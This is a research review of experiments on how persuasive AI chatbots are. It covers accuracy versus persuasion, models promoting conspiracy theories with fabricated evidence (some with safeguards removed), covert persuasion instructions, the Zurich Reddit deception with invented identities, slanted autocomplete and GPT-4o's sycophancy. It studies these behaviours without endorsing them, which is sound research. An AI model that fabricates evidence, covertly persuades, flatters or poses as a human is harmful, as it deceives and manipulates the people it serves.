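The same replies persuaded people more when labeled as coming from an AI than from a human, so the quality of the arguments can't explain the difference. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said that it has no real opinions or only fixed ones. But the replies were about when to exercise, which few people feel strongly about, and they might well argue with an AI about abortion or their own job.

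Evidence from other topics is mixed. Stanford University (2025) reports research by Lu and Tormala in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought the message came from an AI. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who believed their opponent was an AI also moved further towards their opponent's side, though they may have guessed it was an AI because it argued so well. But PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a study in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people realised they were talking to an AI.

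Tomaino's finding also makes the experiment with the slowed-down AI harder to interpret. Its participants didn't know whether their partner was a person, and they rated the AI 7.5 points more humanlike when it wrote short, slow replies. If people argue back more against a partner who seems human, that could explain some of the advantage the AI lost, rather than the claims it left out.

### Persuasion and accuracy

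Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments. It rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. That version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make them more persuasive.

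Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal data. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each of them, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

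False claims might themselves persuade people, or they might just be a by-product of a model producing many claims quickly. The researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the standard instruction to use facts (0.7 points less, which could be due to chance). This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones was not associated with greater persuasion.

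False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also mostly failed to notice the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People who heard more inaccurate claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard more accurate ones.

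### Arguing for things that are false

An AI that argues about tax or immigration can usually find true claims for either side, but it should have more trouble arguing for a conspiracy theory that is false. Research on this began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI received their answers and a rating of how strongly they believed the theory, then tried to talk them out of it. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. The debunking conversations reduced belief in the theories, which raised the question of whether an AI could promote them just as well.

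Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether an AI needs the truth to persuade people. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The figures here are changes from before to after the conversation on a 0 to 100 scale. The experiments had no control group because earlier ones of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

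With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects (11.9 up and 12.9 down). Its safeguards made little difference, since it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In both experiments, participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative than the debunking AI's. Truth had one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI debunked their theory, but only 7% did when it promoted it.

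In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promoting a theory now raised it by only 4.6 points. Promotion weakened partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of cases. In these cases, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it started presenting accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Even when the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's.

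This result probably differs from that of the fabrication test, where permission to make things up did not make the model more persuasive, because the topics differ. There are plenty of true claims to support a position on housing policy, so a false claim only replaces a true one. A model arguing for a false conspiracy theory has fewer good true claims to draw on, so it has fewer arguments to make if it can't invent any.

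Costello and colleagues found that an AI limited to true claims could still mislead by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing true statements side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. Researchers call this paltering. Checking claims one by one won't catch it, because each claim is correct.

The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models at the time. The researchers explicitly allowed them to invent evidence but left their built-in safeguards on. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the models to promote the theory.

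| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. Safeguards didn't stop the other three models, so this resistance isn't the default. Of those three, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect. The models differ in too many other ways to conclude much from this, but it fits the other evidence that an AI doesn't become more persuasive just by lying more.

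Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their views more in both directions, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Politics, age and religiosity made no reliable difference.

People were more careful about what they would repeat in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After conversations in which Claude or Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Participants didn't publish their posts, and people may be less cautious on a real platform.

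Corrections worked well too. After the experiment, an AI explained the deception to the people it had misled and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence and fell to 10% after the correction. However, the corrections came immediately and addressed the exact claims people had just heard, whereas someone misled by a chatbot outside an experiment may never get a correction.

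## Does persuasion by AI last, and does it happen outside experiments?

Researchers usually pay people to talk with a chatbot and measure their opinions within minutes of the conversation. Most of the persuasive effect fades over the following months, and people who use a chatbot for their own purposes seldom discuss politics with it.

### How fast the effect fades

In the 2025 *Science* study of 19 models, more than half of the persuasive effect faded within a month, but 36% to 42% remained.

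Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer to follow up on their experiments with expert persuaders. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The table shows the persuasive effects, with uncertainty ranges for the later ones.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
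| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About 14% of AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it kept shrinking by 60% every month, only 1% would be left after five months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that AI's effect fades faster than that of humans. Faster fading would have been plausible, because AI's long, instant replies may leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend to be less stable. At the follow-up, AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans, though the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI's effect lasts better. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up. Participants from both groups came back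 at similar rates, so dropout probably doesn't explain AI's lead.

About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. But the charity kept the money from the first round, and a short-lived effect can be enough if a persuader needs someone to act only once, such as by donating or voting, and the timing is right.

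Debunking may last longer than persuasion about policy. Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the 2024 experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the reduction was still present two months later. Perhaps it lasted because the AI had answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory. However, those experiments didn't compare debunking with arguments about policy.

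Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tracked the fading more closely. In a pilot in July 2026, they randomly gave 4,423 people one of two versions of a chatbot and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other presented both sides. The one-sided version made people's views of social media 0.17 SD more favourable. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, which chance could explain. The effect on one belief faded less than the others, and after eight weeks people who had used the one-sided version were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

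### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

The pilot prepared for a larger experiment on what happens when a company secretly instructs its chatbot to take sides. A partial precedent came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to notice. Velez and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot that took sides less obviously could change people's views while helping them with ordinary tasks.

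They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones, such as web search and voice, running on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and 4,423 enrolled.
2. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The social media pilot took place during this time.
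3. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction.
4. At the end, everyone rated their support for a basic income. One of the two comparison groups, with 632 people, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. The others chatted about autumn. Everyone then gave their ratings again.

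Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, about anything they liked. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty.

Velez and colleagues chose this issue to make persuasion easy, since few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. They expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end the share had risen to 60%, but the chatbot still mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations. It also sometimes hedged or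 failed to take its assigned side. On average, it argued that side in just 1.2 conversations per person over the eight weeks.

Participants answered on five-point scales, so the figures in the table's second row are converted from those scales. The last row treats support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised effect (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
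| Points on a 0 to 100 scale | about 1 | about 12 |
| Votes for the side the AI argued (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation had almost the same effect as the conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so these participants weren't unusually hard to persuade. The effect of hidden persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, but its uncertainty range runs from zero to 0.069 SD.

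### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

The hidden instruction had a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because persuasive arguments rarely came up. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it averaged 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, per person, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the topic heard more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

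The chatbot also wrote little about a basic income. In a typical conversation that mentioned it, the sentences about it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Secrecy itself doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, because the chatbot in the pilot also hid its purpose and still had about half the effect of the open conversation once people were discussing the intended subject.

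Fading could explain some of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas the hidden arguments might have been weeks old by the final survey. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.10 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the last 24 hours, and 0.06 SD among those who had given it one within the last seven days. These groups depend on what people happened to talk about, so the pattern is only suggestive. If the open conversation's effect faded as in the *Science* study, about 0.14 SD would be left after a month, which is four times the hidden effect instead of ten times. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that could have checked this, but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

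Some participants became suspicious of the chatbot. Those whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased (by 0.12 SD) and slightly more intent on persuading them (by 0.13 SD) than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the control group did and used it as often during the experiment.

The experiment suggests that an instruction this restrained, on an issue like this one, is unlikely to have an average effect above roughly 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Political consequences are still possible, because the uncertainty range for the vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points and, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, a small effect could matter in a close election. They expect weaker effects on issues where opinions are firmer. A company could also use methods they didn't test,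 such as training a model to be persuasive or steering it towards biased sources. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have put some of them on guard.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on people who had not agreed to take part. They ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The AI accounts posed as ordinary users, and for some comments the researchers had an AI guess personal traits, such as age and political leaning, from a user's earlier posts.

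According to Linch, the AI accounts changed people's minds often enough to rank at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, paid raters put GPT-4o's arguments, written in the forum's style, at about the 78th percentile.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and condemned it as manipulation. Users hadn't consented, and the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The accounts also used invented identities to support their arguments, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. After the backlash, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

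The reported ranking is therefore weak evidence. A delta is a public gesture, with no rating of opinion before and after, so a rank among forum users doesn't show how far anyone's opinion moved or for how long. Linch nevertheless thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who want to use AI for harm will lie too. That is a fair point about tactics, but people who post on this forum are asking for counterarguments and intend to read them, which makes them much more like the participants who had the open conversation about a basic income than like those who asked a chatbot for help with a budget.

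### The case that attention is the bottleneck

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the hard part is getting someone's attention. Replacing human persuaders with AI saves money but doesn't solve this problem. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign, but modest given that the model can write arguments at almost no cost.

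Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. The most relevant evidence comes from a campaign that had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, the average shift across all voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points. However, campaigns were experimenting with such messages to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

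Tadepalli's other evidence is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who did about 90% of this spending, lost badly and did worse than their polls predicted. But the failure of these advertisements is weak evidence about how well AI persuades people in conversation. So many things affect a national election that a shift of a point or two from AI would also be hard to see in the result.

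Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches real audiences, and many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and more successful ones may be harder to find.

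Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. This contradicts the experimental results less than it seems to, because Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, holding the public's attention and spreading new ideologies, none of which Hackenburg and colleagues tested. They also warn that, online, the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its persuasiveness.

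### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

If attention is what limits persuasion by AI, it matters how often people bring up politics themselves. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for this purpose (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The two reports are consistent, since 8% of American adults is about 20 million people.

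Records of conversations are better evidence than people's recollections. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that a panel of American volunteers shared. Velez and colleagues counted conversations on their own platform and cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

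| Conversations with | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Politics, government or law | 7.8% |
| Claude | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude | Request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |
| The chatbot built by Velez and colleagues | The 2026 midterm elections | 0.7% |

The broad categories include many conversations that aren't political debate. In the Rutgers panel, 53% of the political conversations were about personal matters such as the user's own taxes or benefits, and 43% were about society at large. About one in 30 of all conversations was therefore about society at large. Over a year, 47% of the panel still had at least one conversation that involved politics, government or law.

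People who do ask about politics rarely check the answers. According to Rutgers University, users requested evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and cited an outside source in 0.36%. When they disputed an answer, they mostly restated a view they already held. Users may disagree with an answer without saying so, but they would seldom challenge a chatbot that slanted its answers.

### Repetition and control

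Even rare conversations could add up, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that repeated conversations might sustain or increase the persuasive effect, and call for research on this. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no growing effect over eight weeks, but with an average of 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, there was hardly any repetition to study. Nobody has yet measured what happens to people who discuss politics with the same slanted chatbot every few days for a year.

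The more serious worry may be who controls the chatbots. A campaign has to win each voter's attention, but a chatbot company already has its users' attention, at least when they bring up politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company can also decide which positions its models will argue for. It could then tilt a political contest even if both sides had equal access to the technology. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. They say its overall effect depends on what it replaces, since much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading.

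Velez and colleagues think commercial pressure and outside scrutiny would limit what a company could do in secret. To have a larger effect, its chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users might notice and leave. Forceful persuasion was easy to notice in their experiment, where people rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 SD more intent on persuading them than the one that chatted about autumn. Outside auditors could also regularly send a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Slanting many topics slightly, instead of pushing one policy, would give auditors more places to find the bias. But they can only report a slant after it has appeared, and an instruction used only in the last few days before an election might influence voters before auditors published anything.

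## Can an AI shift people's views without arguing for anything?

In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot that quietly argued about a basic income shifted views by only 0.034 SD, partly because the subject seldom came up. A writing assistant, by contrast, makes suggestions just when a person is working out what to say about an issue, and they look like help with the wording.

### Autocomplete with a slant

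*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that an AI writing assistant can shift people's views on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which worked like the autocomplete in an email program. Whenever a writer paused, it suggested a continuation in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore. A hidden instruction made the assistant praise social media for half of these writers and criticise it for the other half. The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise GPT-3's suggestions tended to match whatever the writer had already argued.

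Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the negative one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Part of this difference arises simply because any text a writer accepted from the assistant counted as the writer's own. In the survey afterwards, which is better evidence, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The standardised effects were 0.22 for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the negative one, or about 6 points on a scale where individual scores have a standard deviation of 30.

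Laziness doesn't explain the result well. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the AI's help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. The slant was strongest in posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was also clear in posts by those who took four to six minutes.

Few participants said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. The share was 10% among those who already agreed with it and 30% among those who disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, so these groups are based on what participants said afterwards about their earlier views.

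Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that were about 24 words long and favoured the tests. A third had no assistant but first read a list of the AI's arguments. In the survey afterwards, the researchers mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

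People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is a little under 12.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, about the same as the effect of a persuasive conversation, though on different issues. Reading the list of arguments had a smaller effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with the assistant who accepted none of its suggestions.

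In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance, so the researchers could measure how far each person's views moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes one participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal and began, "In my view". The assistant, which now used GPT-4, suggested continuing that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people with an assistant again moved towards the view it suggested, while the control group's did not. Roughly three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them.

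The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after. Neither message reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, who co-wrote the study, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings have reduced AI influence in other studies. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, they reduced how much people adopted a diagnostic aid's bias. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), short warnings cut the effect of AI political persuasion by 48% across two experiments with 3,208 people. Perhaps a warned person can treat a chatbot's arguments with suspicion, whereas a writer has already taken in a suggested idea by the time they decide whether to accept it. But the warnings also differed between studies,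 so the type of influence may not explain the different results. Williams-Ceci suggests testing warnings that appear next to the biased suggestions as people write.

An ordinary assistant would be less biased than the ones in these studies, and most of what people write isn't about topics like the death penalty. On the other hand, participants used the biased assistant only once, and people may use a real one every day. Neither team measured whether the shift in views lasts.

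### Why the suggestions work

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions tell people something new. A writer who had never thought of social media as a way to keep in touch with distant relatives might reasonably think better of it. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the posts showed the assistant's slant from the first sentence. If its arguments were slowly convincing people, they would expect the slant to grow over the course of a post. The early slant is weak evidence, since even the first suggestion can contain a good argument, and accepting a suggestion changes the post whether or not the writer believes it.

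The list of arguments in the later study is a better test of whether information alone explains the effect. Reading the list shifted views less than writing with the assistant did, so something about writing with suggestions seems to add to their influence. People might simply pay more attention to the suggestions, because they may skim a list but have to look at a suggestion that appears in the middle of their own sentence.

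Williams-Ceci gives three other possible explanations:

- **Self-perception.** People without a firm opinion may infer one from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written three sentences in favour of standardised tests may conclude that they must support them.
- **Cognitive dissonance.** People may feel uncomfortable when what they have written conflicts with what they think, and change their opinion to match.
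- **Biased scanning.** Writing with the assistant may leave one side's arguments fresh in memory, so that they come to mind first when the survey asks for an opinion.

The first two explanations depend on what people write, and the third mainly on what they have been thinking about. People who accepted no suggestions can't have been influenced by accepting the AI's words as their own. They probably weren't just people who agreed with the AI from the start, either, since Jakesch and colleagues found that people who agree with an assistant accept more of its suggestions. But someone can ignore a suggestion and then make the same point in their own words, so self-perception and dissonance remain possible. An experiment could help separate the explanations by having some people watch the suggestions appear in another person's essay, so that they see the same arguments at the same moments without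 writing anything themselves.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, suggests how someone can control every sentence and still end up with a slanted essay. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they considered. People are also more easily influenced by arguments they produce or develop themselves, an effect called self-persuasion. The study supports this explanation but can't confirm it, because it wasn't designed to show cause and effect.

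AI help can change people's opinions even when they aren't writing. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people saw search results with an AI-generated summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of something under public debate. Their attitudes and their support for related policies ended up closer to the summary's slant than those of people who saw no summary. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

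### Asking a partisan chatbot for advice

People can also ask a chatbot for facts or advice without knowing it is biased. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant talked to one of three versions of GPT-3.5, which had a hidden liberal instruction, a hidden conservative instruction or a neutral set-up. They sent at least three messages each, and about five on average.

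In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure topics and rated their opinions before and after. One was an idea conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The other was an idea liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. The table converts the results to odds relative to the neutral chatbot. A value of 2 means the odds of a larger shift to the right were twice as high, and 1 means no difference.

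| Participants and topic | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative topic | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Republicans, conservative topic | 0.5 | 1.2 (could be chance) |
| Democrats, liberal topic | 1.0 (could be chance) | 4.2 |
| Republicans, liberal topic | 1.2 (could be chance) | 4.1 |

Party loyalty did little to stop the chatbots from shifting people's views. The conservative chatbot moved Democrats to the right on both kinds of topic, and the liberal one moved Republicans to the left on conservative topics. The conservative chatbot had no clear effect on Republicans' views of conservative topics, which Fisher and colleagues think is because Republicans already supported them. Few people have firm views on the topics tested, so the results don't show that a chatbot could move a Republican as easily on gun control.

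In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drafted a budget, got the chatbot's feedback and then submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. Participants made these changes right after receiving advice, and nearly half had asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so some of the change may be compliance rather than a lasting shift in priorities.

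The partisan chatbots didn't clearly use different persuasion techniques from the neutral one. All three appealed to values and authority about equally often, but they talked about different things. The conservative chatbot brought up safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one brought up equality and vulnerable residents.

Of the people given a partisan chatbot, 54% recognised that it was biased, but their views shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. This fits the finding that warning people about autocomplete didn't work, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Participants also judged the bias after the conversation, so any change in their views could already have affected their answers.

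Fisher and colleagues had expected the neutral chatbot to leave opinions roughly unchanged. It refused to take a side on 76% of the statements in a standard test of political views. Yet on the liberal topics, both Democrats and Republicans became more liberal after talking to it, which may be why the liberal chatbot had no additional effect. The neutral chatbot may have leaned slightly liberal. Another possibility is that learning about the topics changed people's views. Four out of five participants opened by asking what the topic was, and people may like a wildlife law better once they know what it does. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that learned about the topics in another way, and no group that didn't talk to a chatbot.

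### A spoken conversation with no assigned side

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10). Most then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers gave the model no position for one group, the position "not far enough" for another and "too far" for a third. They told it to maintain its position if it could, but never to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views on the subject without talking to an AI, so the comparison removes the effect of thinking aloud about feminism. The table gives each group's shift compared with the control group, converted to a 0 to 100 scale.

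| GPT-4o's position | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | 9.6 towards "not far enough" |
| "Too far" | 3.8 towards "too far" |
| None | 3.7 towards "not far enough" |

Even when GPT-4o was not told to take a side, it shifted people's views in one direction about as far as it shifted them in the other direction when told to take that side. The shift without instructions was larger among people who initially thought feminism had gone too far, so the model was not just reinforcing people's existing views.

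Frantzi and colleagues attribute the shift to a leaning that GPT-4o picked up in training. The way it argued fits this explanation. It introduced facts or examples in 98% of conversations when it defended "not far enough" and in 88% when it defended "too far". When users disagreed, it responded to their reasons 83% of the time if it was defending "not far enough" but only 24% of the time if it was defending "too far", where it changed the subject more often.

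Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased model could produce the same pattern if good arguments that feminism has gone too far are harder to find than good arguments that it has not. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought more socially acceptable after discussing the subject with a polite voice. The experiment covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and it measured opinions only right after the conversation.

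GPT-4o was also sycophantic in 98% of the conversations in which it had no position: it affirmed the user and avoided real challenge. Across all three groups, people who spoke with a sycophantic AI felt that it agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions didn't change more. So few conversations were free of sycophancy that a modest link between sycophancy and opinion change would have been hard to detect. Still, the ratings suggest that how persuasive a conversation feels is a poor guide to how much it has changed someone's mind.

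### Is the influence legitimate?

A shift of 3.7 points could mean that a chatbot has passed on its bias or that people have learned something relevant. Telling these apart requires a standard for good influence, but people who disagree about feminism will also disagree about which direction of change is right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard based on how opinions change rather than where they end up.

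Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question experts who disagree. Then they survey everyone again. Hewitt and colleagues reason that people with different political views can accept this process as fair even if they dislike a particular result. If talking to an AI changes opinions in the same way, that is some initial evidence that its influence is acceptable too.

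The study used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate, voting and chatbots. In it, 4,088 Americans each chatted for about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The only instruction to the models was not to reveal their name or maker. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked about travel.

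Individual ratings moved by an average of 9.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale for proposals about American politics, and by 13.0 points for those about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, including random drift, so they do not measure persuasion. For the benchmark, Hewitt and colleagues averaged the changes for each proposal, so that opposite movements cancelled out, and compared these averages with the polls. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, but not in the control group. The six models had similar effects on opinions, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

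The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 3.1 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations. Opinions in general became slightly more spread out after people talked to an AI, although not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a fellow citizen with opposing views would.

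The main objection to the benchmark is that two processes can change opinions in the same direction for very different reasons. Suppose a deliberative poll raises support for nuclear power because participants hear from engineers and critics and weigh what both say. A chatbot could match the poll's result with flattery or an invented safety statistic. This could realistically happen, since false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results don't imply similar mechanisms, and they advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark.

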